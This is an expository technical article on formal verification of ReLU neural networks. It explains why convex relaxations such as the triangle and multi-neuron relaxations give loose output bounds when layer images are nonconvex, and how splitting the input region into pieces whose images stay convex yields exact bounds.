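# Exact neural network bounds by splitting the input region into pieces whose images stay convex

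## Background: networks, convex sets and bounds on outputs

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs meet some requirement for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because a region of real-valued inputs has infinitely many points and a network that behaves well on a large sample may still fail on an untested input. Verifiers instead compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region, and derive bounds from that set. Convex sets are a popular choice because a computer can optimise over them efficiently, but the sets of values inside a network are often not convex, and the bounds can then be wider than the true range of outputs. *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies, among other things, a remedy that cuts the input region into convex pieces whose images remain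 convex at every layer, bounds each piece, and combines the results.

### Bounding an output over a region

The usual motivating case is robustness to small input changes. For example, a classifier might label an image x₀ of a handwritten digit as a 7. The network computes a score fⱼ(x) for each class j, and the label is the class with the highest score. If every pixel can change by at most ε, the permitted images form the box X = {x : |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel}. The classifier is robust on X when f₇(x) − fⱼ(x) > 0 for every x in X and every class j other than 7. An instance in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, can, for example, consist of little more than a digit classifier, one input image, a threshold ε and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

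Subtracting two scores is an affine operation, so we can append it to the network and treat the margin f₇ − fⱼ as an output. The network is then robust on X exactly when the minimum of each such output over X is positive. Other requirements have a similar form. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the general problem as showing that x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y, where Y might be the set of commands that a controller may safely issue.

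The exact bounds of an output are its minimum and maximum over the region. Bounds are sound if the interval between them contains every value the output takes there, even if the interval is wider than necessary. If the smallest margin on X is 0.2, for example, a sound lower bound of 0.1 proves that the network is robust, but a sound lower bound of −0.3 is too loose to prove it. Loose bounds therefore fail to certify some robust networks, but as long as they are sound, they never certify a network falsely.

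Here, a complete verifier is one that returns exact bounds for every network and every input polytope (a kind of region that includes boxes, defined below). Liu and colleagues instead define completeness in terms of yes-or-no answers, requiring that the verifier never answer "unknown" and that any violation it reports be real. Exact bounds also settle the robustness question in that sense, because the sign of the smallest margin determines whether the network is robust. Verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations, as Shmuel and Katz (2026) recall in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, so unless P = NP every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some instances.

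### Polytopes, affine maps and ReLU layers

A ReLU network alternates affine maps, x ↦ Ax + b, with the function ρ(z) = max(z, 0) applied to each coordinate. The name abbreviates "rectified linear unit". Written out, such a network is

f = W_{L+1} ∘ ρ ∘ W_L ∘ … ∘ ρ ∘ W₁,

where each W is an affine map. Each coordinate to which the network applies ρ is a neuron. It is convenient to count the affine maps and the applications of ρ as separate layers, as Mao and colleagues do.

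A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A convex polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The box X above is one, with two inequalities per pixel. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and every convex polytope is the convex hull of its finitely many corners. The image of a region at some layer, also called its reachable set, is the set of values the layer takes as the input ranges over the region.

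An affine map x ↦ Ax + b sends convex polytopes to convex polytopes. If a point p lies a third of the way from q to r, then Ap + b lies a third of the way from Aq + b to Ar + b, and the same holds for any other fraction. The map therefore sends segments to segments, which means it sends convex sets to convex sets. The image of a polytope with corners v₁, …, v_k is the convex hull of the points Av₁ + b, …, Av_k + b, so it is also a polytope.

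A ReLU layer may not preserve convexity. On a region where no coordinate changes sign, ρ is linear because it keeps the nonnegative coordinates and sets the others to 0. In d dimensions there are 2ᵈ sign patterns. Intersecting a polytope P with the region of one pattern only adds linear inequalities, so the result is a polytope (or empty), and ρ maps it linearly onto another polytope. ρ(P) is the union of these image polytopes, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

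A ReLU layer can map a convex set to a nonconvex one. For example, let P be the segment of points (t, −t) with −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. The layer maps (t, −t) to (t, 0) when t ≥ 0 and to (0, −t) when t ≤ 0. The image is an L made of two segments that meet at the origin. It is not convex because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (½, ½). Its convex hull is the full triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

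The number of polytopes needed in the union depends on which neurons are unstable. A neuron is unstable on a region if its input takes both signs there, and stable otherwise. A stable neuron acts as the identity or as zero throughout the region, so it creates no new part, and a layer with m unstable neurons turns one polytope into a union of at most 2ᵐ. If every neuron is stable, the whole network is an affine map on the region. Stability depends on both the neuron and the region. For example, ρ(x) is unstable on [−1, 1] but stable on both [−1, 0] and [0, 1].

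### The triangle relaxation and linear programming

A convex relaxation replaces the relation y = ρ(x) with a convex set of pairs (x, y) that contains its graph. On the interval [−1, 1], the graph consists of two segments, one from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its convex hull is the triangle with those three points as corners. The side from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) gives y ≥ 0, the side from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives y ≥ x, and the side from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

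The same construction works for any interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, where the upper side becomes y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced these constraints to verification. They are loosest at the bend, x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). This maximum is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and about 0.09 on [−0.1, 1]. A stable neuron has no bend inside its interval, so its relaxation is exact.

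The triangle depends on l and u, the bounds on the neuron's input. Ehlers first computes these bounds by interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron forward through the layers, and then tightens them by linear programming. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear equations and inequalities, and solvers can find its true optimum efficiently. Here the variables are the values of all the neurons before and after ρ. The constraints are the inequalities of the input region, one equation for each coordinate of each affine layer, and the triangle inequalities for each unstable neuron (a stable neuron needs only y = x or y = 0). Minimising and maximising a variable under these constraints gives a lower and an upper bound on it. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, so Ehlers can repeat the process.

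The same linear program gives a lower bound on the output. The neuron values produced by any input in the region satisfy all the constraints, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum, and the bound is sound. The bound may be below the true minimum, because the program can attain its minimum at a combination of neuron values that no input produces.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, apply this to robustness by minimising the margin against each competing class in turn. If all the minima are positive, no permitted change can alter the label. Solving these programs for every example was too slow, so they instead computed a lower bound from the dual program, which takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. Using this bound in training, they obtained a classifier for MNIST,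 a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a provable test error below 5.8% against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Loose bounds can be enough when training has fitted the network to them, but a network trained without verification in mind has not been fitted in this way.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle is a single-neuron relaxation, meaning that it encloses each ReLU separately. It is the tightest such relaxation that involves only the neuron's scalar input x and its output y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives a stronger relaxation of one neuron by including the affine function that computes x from the previous layer. From here on, "single-neuron relaxation" refers only to relaxations that involve just x and y.

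What the triangle leaves out is any relation between neurons. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, give a small example with two ReLUs, y₁ = ρ(x₁) and y₂ = ρ(x₂), whose inputs satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2. Each input ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangles give y₁ ≤ x₁/2 + 1 and y₂ ≤ x₂/2 + 1, which add up to

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2.

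But ρ(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and |x₁| + |x₂| is at most 2, so in fact

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The second inequality is linear, but analyzing one neuron at a time cannot produce it, because it holds only because x₁ and x₂ cannot both be large. A multi-neuron relaxation is a convex enclosure that constrains several ReLUs jointly, so it can include such inequalities. In a network that Singh and colleagues build around this pair, adding the second inequality lowers the upper bound on the output from 5 to 4, the true maximum.

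The effect grows with depth. Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that encloses the outputs of a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons each. The volume was about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single-neuron constraints, 5.1 × 10⁷ when they grouped neurons in pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ when they grouped them in triples. Volume exaggerates the gain somewhat because the box has ten dimensions, so the first drop corresponds to sides about five times shorter on average. That is still a large difference when a margin has to stay above zero.

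Joint constraints take more computation. The best enclosure of n ReLUs is the convex hull of up to 2ⁿ polytopes, one per sign pattern, and computing a convex hull can take exponential time in the number of neurons. Practical tools therefore use approximations. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) uses approximate hulls and verifies up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks. Shmuel and Katz generate joint constraints for only a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons. Adding these constraints let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more queries on digit classifiers in 17% less time. The winning tool at VNN-COMP 2026 relies mainly on linear bounds that are quick to compute, combined with branch and bound, which splits a problem wherever its bounds are too loose.

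For theory it helps to ignore the cost and ask what the best possible relaxation of this type could do. Mao and colleagues call it P1, the tightest layerwise relaxation. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Start with the input polytope S.
2. Form the layer's input-output graph over S, that is, all pairs (v, g(v)) with v in S, where g is the layer's function.
3. Take the convex hull of this graph and keep its inequalities as constraints.
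4. Project the hull onto the output coordinates. The result, which equals the convex hull of g(S), becomes the S of the next layer.

A final linear program over all the constraints yields the bounds. Affine layers lose no precision, since the graph of an affine map over a polytope is convex. At a ReLU layer, P1 treats all the neurons jointly and uses the actual shape of S. If S were a box, the inputs would vary independently and the joint hull would be no tighter than the separate triangles, so all of the gain comes from relations between the inputs. Despite its name, the "optimal layer-wise convex relaxation" in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) is weaker than P1, because on ReLU networks it applies the triangle to each neuron over an interval.

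Mao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that computes ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1], so its output is always 0. The first affine layer makes two copies of the input, a = x and b = x, the ReLU layer computes c = ρ(a) and d = ρ(b), and the last layer returns f = c − d. Interval arithmetic bounds c and d by [0, 1], and therefore f by [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives tighter bounds of [−0.5, 0.5]. For a given x, it lets c and d independently take any value between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. This range is widest at x = 0, where it runs from 0 to ½, so c and d can differ by at most ½.

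Under P1, the input set of the ReLU layer is the segment where a = b, and the graph over it consists of the points (x, x, ρ(x), ρ(x)). These points all satisfy the linear equation c = d, so every point in their convex hull does too, and the linear program returns exactly 0 for both bounds.

The hull still contains a point with x = 0 and c = d = ½, which no input produces. This is harmless here because the output pair (½, ½) does occur, at x = ½. But in the L-shaped image described earlier, the convex hull adds a point (½, ½) that the layer never outputs, and a later layer can turn such a point into a loose bound even under P1.

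## How convexity is lost inside a network and why bounds become loose

When a layer's image is not convex, P1 allows points that no input produces, which can loosen the final bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show this on a network with two inputs in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and prove that the error can be arbitrarily large.

### A network with two inputs

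The input region is the square X = [−1, 1]². The first affine layer computes

v₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

v₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

A ReLU layer then computes u = ρ(v), and the output is

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

Because |z| = ρ(z) + ρ(−z), this last formula amounts to an affine layer, a second ReLU layer with four neurons, and a sum.

The first affine layer maps the square X to a tilted rectangle, sending the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (−3, 0), (0, −3), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). On this rectangle, v₁ and v₂ each take positive and negative values, so both neurons are unstable. The coordinate axes cut the rectangle into four parts, and ρ acts differently on each.

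| Signs of v₁, v₂ | Corners of the part | Image under ρ |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | the same triangle |
| +, − | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1), (0, −3) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| −, + | (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2), (−3, 0) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| −, − | (0, 0), (−3, 0), (0, −3) | the point (0, 0) |

Together these images form a triangle with two protruding segments, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and one from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The segments appear because ρ flattens the parts of the rectangle outside the positive quadrant onto the axes, and those parts extend further along the axes than the triangle does.

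The exact range of f over this shape is [1, 2]. In the triangle neither coordinate exceeds 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂, which lies between 1 and 2. On the horizontal segment f = (u₁ − 1) + 1 = u₁, which also runs from 1 to 2. By symmetry, f has the same range on the vertical segment.

The convex hull of the image is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains (1, 1), the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and f is 0 there. No input gives u = (1, 1), but P1 includes this point, so its lower bound is 0. The upper bound stays at 2 because f is convex, so its maximum over the hull is at a corner, and inputs in X reach all three corners. P1 therefore returns [0, 2]. If the requirement were f ≥ 0.5, the network would satisfy it by a clear margin, but P1 could not prove it.

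The triangle relaxation also returns [0, 2] on this network. It admits more points after the first ReLU layer, with u₁ + u₂ as high as 2.8 where P1 allows at most 2, but the extra points do not change the bounds on f. Relaxing the neurons jointly therefore gives no tighter bounds here, even though it was exact for ρ(x) − ρ(x). Cutting X into suitable pieces recovers the exact bounds, as a later section shows.

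### Why later layers cannot remove the point

It may seem that the constraints on the second half of the network should rule out u = (1, 1), since there are more of them and they are all valid. To see why they do not, it helps to write out the solution that the linear program finds:

- x = (−1, 0)
- v = (½, ½)
- u = (1, 1)
- all four neurons of the second ReLU layer are 0 before and after ρ
- f = 0

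The real network gives u = (½, ½) and f = 1 at this input, so the step from v to u is wrong, but it still satisfies P1's constraints. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce v = (2, −1) and v = (−1, 2), which give u = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2). The average of these two runs is x = (−1, 0), v = (½, ½), u = (1, 1). A convex hull contains the average of any two of its points, so it contains this one. The remaining listed values are what the network computes from u = (1, 1), so they satisfy the later constraints too.

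The same argument works in general. Each constraint in P1 involves only two neighbouring layers. Let S be the set that P1 admits at some layer, and let g be the function of the next layer. P1 builds its next constraints from the graph of g over all of S, so the pair (s, g(s)) satisfies them for every point s in S. The point g(s) then belongs to the set admitted at the following layer, and repeating this step up to the output extends s to a complete solution of the linear program. Adding the constraints of later layers therefore leaves the set admitted at an earlier layer unchanged, which is the first of two lemmas that Mao and colleagues prove.

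Their other lemma turns this into a statement about bounds. Split the network at any layer into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁. The set that P1 admits after f₁ is convex and contains f₁(X), so it contains the whole convex hull conv(f₁(X)). Each point of that hull extends to a complete solution whose output is the value of f₂ there. Hence

lower bound from P1 ≤ minimum of f₂ over conv(f₁(X)),

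upper bound from P1 ≥ maximum of f₂ over conv(f₁(X)).

P1's bound is no tighter than the one obtained by keeping only the exact convex hull of an intermediate image and then bounding the rest of the network exactly. It may be looser, because f₂ can contain further ReLU layers at which P1 admits more points. The inequalities hold for every choice of splitting layer, so if taking the hull at even one layer gives a loose bound, P1's bound is at least as loose.

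A nonconvex image does not always make the bounds loose. If the example's output were u₁ + u₂, its range would be [0, 2] on both the image and the hull, because a linear function reaches its extremes over a hull at the corners, which always belong to the original set. For the same reason, P1 gives exact bounds on every network with only one ReLU layer. The bounds become loose when a later ReLU layer bends the output so that it takes a value outside the true range at one of the unreachable points. This requires at least two ReLU layers, as in the example.

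### How large the error can be

In the example, the lower bound is off by 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. For every input polytope X with more than one point and every T > 0, they construct a ReLU network whose lower bound under P1 is at least T below the true minimum.

Since X has more than one point, some affine map sends it onto an interval of positive length, and rescaling turns that interval into [−1, 1]. Call the resulting number t. The next affine layer computes the pair (t + 1, t), and a ReLU layer turns this into (t + 1, ρ(t)), because t + 1 is never negative. As t goes from −1 to 0, the pair moves along the horizontal axis from (0, 0) to (1, 0). As t goes from 0 to 1, it moves diagonally from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the image is a path with one bend.

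The straight line between the two ends of the path passes through (1, 0.5), which is not on the path but is in its convex hull. Writing the pair as (p, q), the rest of the network computes

f = 2T|p − 1| + 2T|q − 0.5|,

which is 0 at (1, 0.5). On the horizontal part of the path q is 0, so the second term alone equals T. On the diagonal part the pair is (1 + s, s) with s between 0 and 1, and f = 2Ts + 2T|s − 0.5|. This equals T for s up to 0.5 and is larger after that. The true minimum is therefore T, whereas by the second lemma P1 returns a lower bound of at most 0. Changing the sign of the output gives a network whose upper bound is too high by at least T.

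This construction alone would be a weak result, because T only scales the output. The exact range of f is [T, 3T] and P1 returns [0, 3T], which is 1.5 times as long for every T, so the error does not grow relative to the size of the output.

Mao and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about the ratio between the length of P1's interval and the length of the exact one. They again use a bent path, from (0, 2) to (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the function h = u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1). This function is 0 on the whole path, because u₁ = 0 on the first segment and u₁ + u₂ = 1 on the second. Inside the hull it is positive, with a maximum of ¼ at (½, 1). They scale h until this maximum is 2T and approximate the result with a ReLU network to within ½. The true output then varies by at most 1, while P1's interval has length at least 2T − 1, which exceeds T when T > 1.

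A variant of the ρ(x) − ρ(x) network shows the same thing without any approximation. P1 was exact there because the network computed both copies of ρ(x) in the same layer. The variant computes p = ρ(x) in the first ReLU layer, passes q = x through that layer unchanged (as ρ(x + 1) − 1, which equals x on [−1, 1]), and applies ρ to q only in the second ReLU layer. The output p − ρ(q) is still always 0, but the pairs (p, q) now follow a bent path from (0, −1) to (0, 0) to (1, 1). The convex hull of this path contains the midpoint of its endpoints, (½, 0), where p − ρ(q) = ½. P1 therefore returns [0, ½] for a function that is constantly 0, only because the network computes one of the terms a layer later. Multiplying the output by a constant can make this interval arbitrarily long.

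### Constraints that span several layers

These failures occur because P1 treats one layer at a time, so the obvious remedy is to add constraints that connect more distant layers. Mao and colleagues define P_r as the relaxation that takes the convex hull of the graph of every r consecutive layers. In the two-input example, r = 3 is enough. Three layers span from v to the outputs of the second ReLU layer. The set of values of v is exactly the tilted rectangle, and f is a linear function of those outputs, so its bounds over the hull are exact.

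If r equals the total number of layers L, then P_r takes the convex hull of the whole network's graph and always returns exact bounds, but computing this hull is at least as hard as finding the bounds. Shorter windows would take less computation, but Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed share α below 1, even nine tenths, there are networks for which windows covering that share of the layers don't give exact bounds.

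They take a network f₂ ∘ f₁ on which P1 fails and insert identity layers, which pass every value on unchanged, between the two parts. This makes the network deeper without changing the function it computes. Each window covers a share α of the total depth, so the windows also grow, but more slowly than the inserted stretch because α is less than 1. With enough identity layers, no window is long enough to contain both a value from before the end of f₁ and a value computed by f₂.

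For the two-input example, f₁ has two layers (an affine map and ρ) and f₂ has three. With α = ½, the recipe in the proof gives a 12-layer network with 7 identity layers and 6-layer windows. With α = 0.9, it gives a 60-layer network with 55 identity layers and 54-layer windows.

In such a network, the point u = (1, 1) is still allowed for the same reasons as before. Windows that start in f₁ allow it because it is the average of two genuine runs. Windows that start at a copy of u must allow every point in the set admitted there, along with whatever the remaining layers compute from that point. Only constraints linking v directly to the second ReLU layer could have excluded (1, 1), and the inserted layers put the two too far apart for one window to cover both. The same construction applied to the bent path shows that the error can again exceed any T, and Mao and colleagues extend the result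 on relative error in the same way.

A practical tool could defeat this particular construction by detecting identity layers and deleting them before it starts. The theorem applies to a relaxation of the unmodified network, and it is useful because it shows that longer windows postpone the loss of information but do not rule it out.

Similar results hold for other activation functions. For P1, Mao and colleagues cover every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Networks with these activations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. One network can therefore follow the bent path so closely that its image is still not convex, and a second network can approximate a function whose minimum is at a point in the hull that the first network never reaches.

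For longer windows the proof needs a replacement for the identity layers, since functions such as the logistic sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and tanh do not pass values on unchanged. The replacement uses the symmetry of these functions. An affine map places two reachable points at −c and c in every coordinate, and their unreachable midpoint at 0. Because σ(−c) + σ(c) = 1 and σ(0) = ½, the image of the midpoint is still halfway between the other two after the activation. An affine layer then moves all three back to −c, c and 0, and the network can repeat this pair of layers as often as the proof requires. The sigmoid is one-to-one, so no reachable point can land on the image of the midpoint. The same argument works for tanh, where the values at −c and c average to 0.

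### From the single-neuron barrier to a universal one

Researchers knew of a barrier for convex relaxations before this work, but they attributed it to relaxing neurons one at a time. Salman and colleagues named the barrier in 2019 and proved that many methods, including several dual methods, cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program with the triangle relaxation. To find out whether this limit mattered in practice, they solved that linear program to optimality on a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

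One digit classifier had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples. For changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, an exact solver with a time limit placed the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some permitted change between 4.18% and 5.78%. The triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 10.04% on this share, and Wong and Kolter's faster method gave 13.40%, so solving the linear program exactly closed less than half of the gap to the true share. The triangle relaxation was tighter for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. For one such network and changes of up to 0.1, it gave 17.24%, while the true share was 14.45%.

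In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better choice of network could avoid the problem. Every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. But this fails for functions of two variables as simple as max(x, y), which no finite ReLU network can compute with exact triangle bounds on every input box. In their proof, they consider a neighborhood of a point on the diagonal x = y, small enough that every neuron either keeps its sign there or changes it exactly on the diagonal. In this neighborhood, the triangle relaxation of the full network is no tighter than that of a single ReLU plus a linear term, and they show by direct calculation that the latter's upper bound is too high.

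Multi-neuron relaxations keep some of the relations between neurons that the triangle discards, so they can improve on the best bound available from separate triangles, sometimes by a great deal. However, the theorems about P1 and P_r show that they cannot reach exact bounds on every network. Singh and colleagues presented their relaxation as overcoming the barrier, and Shmuel and Katz still wrote in 2026 that multi-neuron relaxation "bypasses the convex barrier". This is right if the barrier is the best bound available from separate triangles. Because joint constraints can also fall short of exact bounds, Mao and colleagues argue that "single-neuron barrier" is a misnomer and propose the name "universal convex barrier". They have also formalized all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

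The universal barrier is that, for each choice of relaxation, input polytope and error threshold, there is a ReLU network on which the error exceeds the threshold. The theorems do not show that P1 is loose on a typical network, or on any network that training would produce. In each construction, Mao and colleagues designed the later layers to produce a value outside the true range at an unreachable point. Salman and colleagues measured looseness on trained networks, but only for the triangle relaxation, so we cannot tell from their results how P1 would perform. Computing P1 on large networks takes a great deal of computation. Experiments with weaker multi-neuron relaxations could not have established the barrier, because a relaxation with more resources might still have succeeded where they gave loose results.

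The result also concerns networks rather than the functions they compute, so it is weaker in one respect than that of Baader and colleagues, who showed that no network computing the maximum function has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. Under P1, every function that a ReLU network computes has some network with exact bounds on a given polytope. Mao and colleagues construct one by appending layers that clip the output to its exact range. These layers leave the function unchanged on X and keep the relaxed output within that range. Building them requires already knowing the exact bounds, so the construction can't be used to find those bounds. Mao and colleagues conclude that, for a given network, a convex relaxation can only be one component of a complete verifier that also divides the problem into parts.

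## Why convex images give exact bounds

All the looseness in the previous section came from points in the convex hull of an image but not in the image itself. A convex set is its own convex hull, so if a region's image is convex at every layer, P1 adds no such points and its bounds are exact.

### One region

Let X be a convex polytope of inputs, let S₀ = X, and let Sⱼ be the image of X after layer j, counting affine maps and applications of ρ as separate layers. Mao and colleagues prove by induction that if every Sⱼ is convex, the set that P1 admits after layer j is exactly Sⱼ.

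P1 starts from X, so the claim holds for S₀. Suppose it holds before layer j, which applies the function g. After the layer, P1 admits the convex hull of g(Sⱼ₋₁), which is conv(Sⱼ). Sⱼ is convex by assumption, so conv(Sⱼ) = Sⱼ, and the claim also holds after layer j. At the last layer, the admitted set is the true set of outputs, so its minimum and maximum are the exact bounds.

This explains why P1 was exact for ρ(x) − ρ(x) when both ReLUs were in the same layer. The hidden pair (c, d) runs along a straight segment there, so every image is convex. In the variant that applies one ReLU a layer later, the hidden pair follows a bent path, so the lemma does not apply.

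### Convexity after the next affine map is enough

The lemma still holds if an image is nonconvex immediately after a ReLU layer, provided that it is convex again after the next affine map.

Taking convex hulls commutes with affine maps, so W(conv(S)) = conv(W(S)) for every affine map W and set S. Suppose P1 admits exactly the true set S just before a ReLU layer. After the layer it admits conv(ρ(S)), which may be larger than the true image ρ(S). After the next affine map W it admits W(conv(ρ(S))), which equals conv(W(ρ(S))). If W(ρ(S)) is convex, this is the true image again. The induction can therefore step from one affine map to the next, and the sets in between need not be convex.

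An affine map can turn a non-convex image into a convex one. The L-shaped image from the first section, with ends (1, 0) and (0, 1), is an example. If the next affine map sends (p, q) to p − q, the L and its hull both map onto the interval [−1, 1]. The false point (½, ½) lands on 0, but so does (0, 0), which is in the L, so the false point adds no false outputs in later layers. By contrast, the affine map that sends (p, q) to (p + q, p − q) is one-to-one, and it turns the L into a V, which is still not convex.

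When an affine map reduces a layer to a single number, the image is always convex, because a continuous function maps a connected region onto an interval. The last ReLU layer of a network with one output therefore never needs to be checked for convexity. With several outputs, the joint image may be nonconvex, but this doesn't affect the bounds on each output, because a coordinate has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

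### An unstable neuron with a convex image

If every neuron is stable on a region, the network is affine there and all the images are convex. The condition can also hold when neurons are unstable, which is what makes it more than a restatement of stability. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with the maximum of two numbers in the unit square [0, 1]², written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ρ(x₁ − x₂).

The first affine layer computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂, the ReLU layer computes c = ρ(a) and d = ρ(b), and the output is f = c + d. Since b is never negative, d = b. The neuron that computes c is unstable because a ranges over [−1, 1].

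The affine layer maps the square to a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The line a = 0 cuts it into two triangles. On the right one, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), ρ changes nothing. The left one has corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and ρ flattens it onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). That segment is already a side of the right triangle, so the whole image is the triangle

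c ≥ 0, d ≥ 0, c + d ≤ 1,

which is convex. In the two-input network of the previous section, by contrast, the flattened segments stuck out beyond the triangle.

P1 relates a, b and c by four inequalities: c ≥ 0, c ≥ a, c ≤ 1 − b and c ≤ a + b. The third gives f = c + b ≤ 1. Since c and b are nonnegative, f ≥ 0. P1 therefore returns the exact range, [0, 1], without splitting.

The triangle relaxation replaces the last two inequalities with c ≤ (a + 1)/2. This gives f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). At that corner, a = 0, so c is actually 0, but the relaxation allows c = ½. Baader and colleagues use the same calculation as the last step of their proof that every ReLU network that computes the maximum has this problem.

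Grouping unstable neurons, as Singh and colleagues do, would not help here. There is only one unstable neuron, so Mao and colleagues find that this relaxation reduces to the triangle and returns 1.5 for groups of any size. The useful inequality is c ≤ 1 − b, which relates the unstable neuron to the input of a stable one. Deriving it requires the joint shape of a and b, but a relaxation weaker than P1 can do this by handling one ReLU output at a time, together with all the inputs of its layer.

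With only two numbers, P1 would be exact in any case, because the network has a single ReLU layer. The hidden triangle's convexity matters when more layers follow. For example, we can compute max(x₁, x₂, x₃) by first taking m = max(x₁, x₂) and then max(m, x₃). The first ReLU layer passes x₃ through unchanged, so the layer's image is a prism, the product of the triangle and the interval [0, 1]. Since x₃ does not depend on the first two numbers, the pair (m, x₃) fills the unit square again, and the second stage repeats the first. Every image stays convex however many numbers there are, so one piece is always enough. Splitting on neurons takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows, as a later section shows.

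Although the bounds are exact, the linear program may not identify an input that attains them. In the two-number case, the point x = (½, ½), c = ½, d = ½ satisfies all of P1's constraints and gives f = 1, but the true output at that input is ½. The hidden pair (½, ½) does occur, but the input that produces it is (1, ½). The induction guarantees that each admitted value occurs somewhere in the region, but not that the values at different layers belong to the same input. A user who needs a counterexample must therefore trace the output value back through the network or search for an input separately.

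### Several pieces

Most regions do not have convex images at every layer, so the general result allows several pieces. Let H₁, …, H_ν be convex polytopes inside X. Mao and colleagues assume that

- the image of each piece is a convex polytope after every affine map that follows a ReLU layer, and
- the outputs of the pieces together make up all the outputs, so f(X) = f(H₁) ∪ … ∪ f(H_ν).

When X is split into pieces whose images stay convex, the smallest lower bound that P1 returns on the pieces is the exact minimum of f over X, and the largest upper bound is the exact maximum. This follows because P1 is exact on each piece, by the previous argument, and the minimum of a union of sets is the smallest of their minima. The Lean formalization includes this proof.

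Convexity ensures that every bound is attained by some input in the piece, so the combined interval is no wider than the true range. The condition on the outputs ensures that the interval contains the whole true range.

If the pieces cover X but their images are not convex, the result is still sound. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves this for upper bounds from linear programming by dividing X into disjoint parts and showing that the largest bound over the parts is valid for X. An input that attains the true maximum lies in one of the parts and satisfies that part's relaxed constraints, so that part's bound is at least the true maximum. A verifier can therefore stop before all the images are convex and still have valid, though perhaps loose, bounds. Missing some outputs is more serious, even if every image is convex, because the interval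 may then be too narrow and a verifier that relied on it could falsely certify a network.

The network with the bent path from the previous section, for which P1 returned [0, 3T] instead of [T, 3T], needs only two pieces. If we cut its input interval [−1, 1] at t = 0, where the path bends, the hidden pair (p, q) follows a straight segment on each half. On the left half, f falls steadily from 3T to T. On the right half, it stays at T until q reaches 0.5 and then rises to 3T. P1 returns [T, 3T] on both halves, so the combined bounds are exact for every T.

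The right half still has unstable neurons because the output includes the term 2T|q − 0.5|, and q − 0.5 changes sign there. The image after the second ReLU layer therefore has a bend, but the last affine map adds the coordinates up into one number, so the outputs form an interval, which is convex. Cutting again at q = 0.5 would make every neuron stable but would not improve the bounds.

Either half also produces the full range [T, 3T] by itself, so the result would let us drop the other. In general, the pieces may overlap, and they may leave parts of X uncovered as long as those parts produce no new outputs. For example, half of a symmetric region is enough if the network satisfies f(−x) = f(x) by construction. If we don't know in advance which parts are redundant, covering all of X is the simplest way to guarantee that no output is missing.

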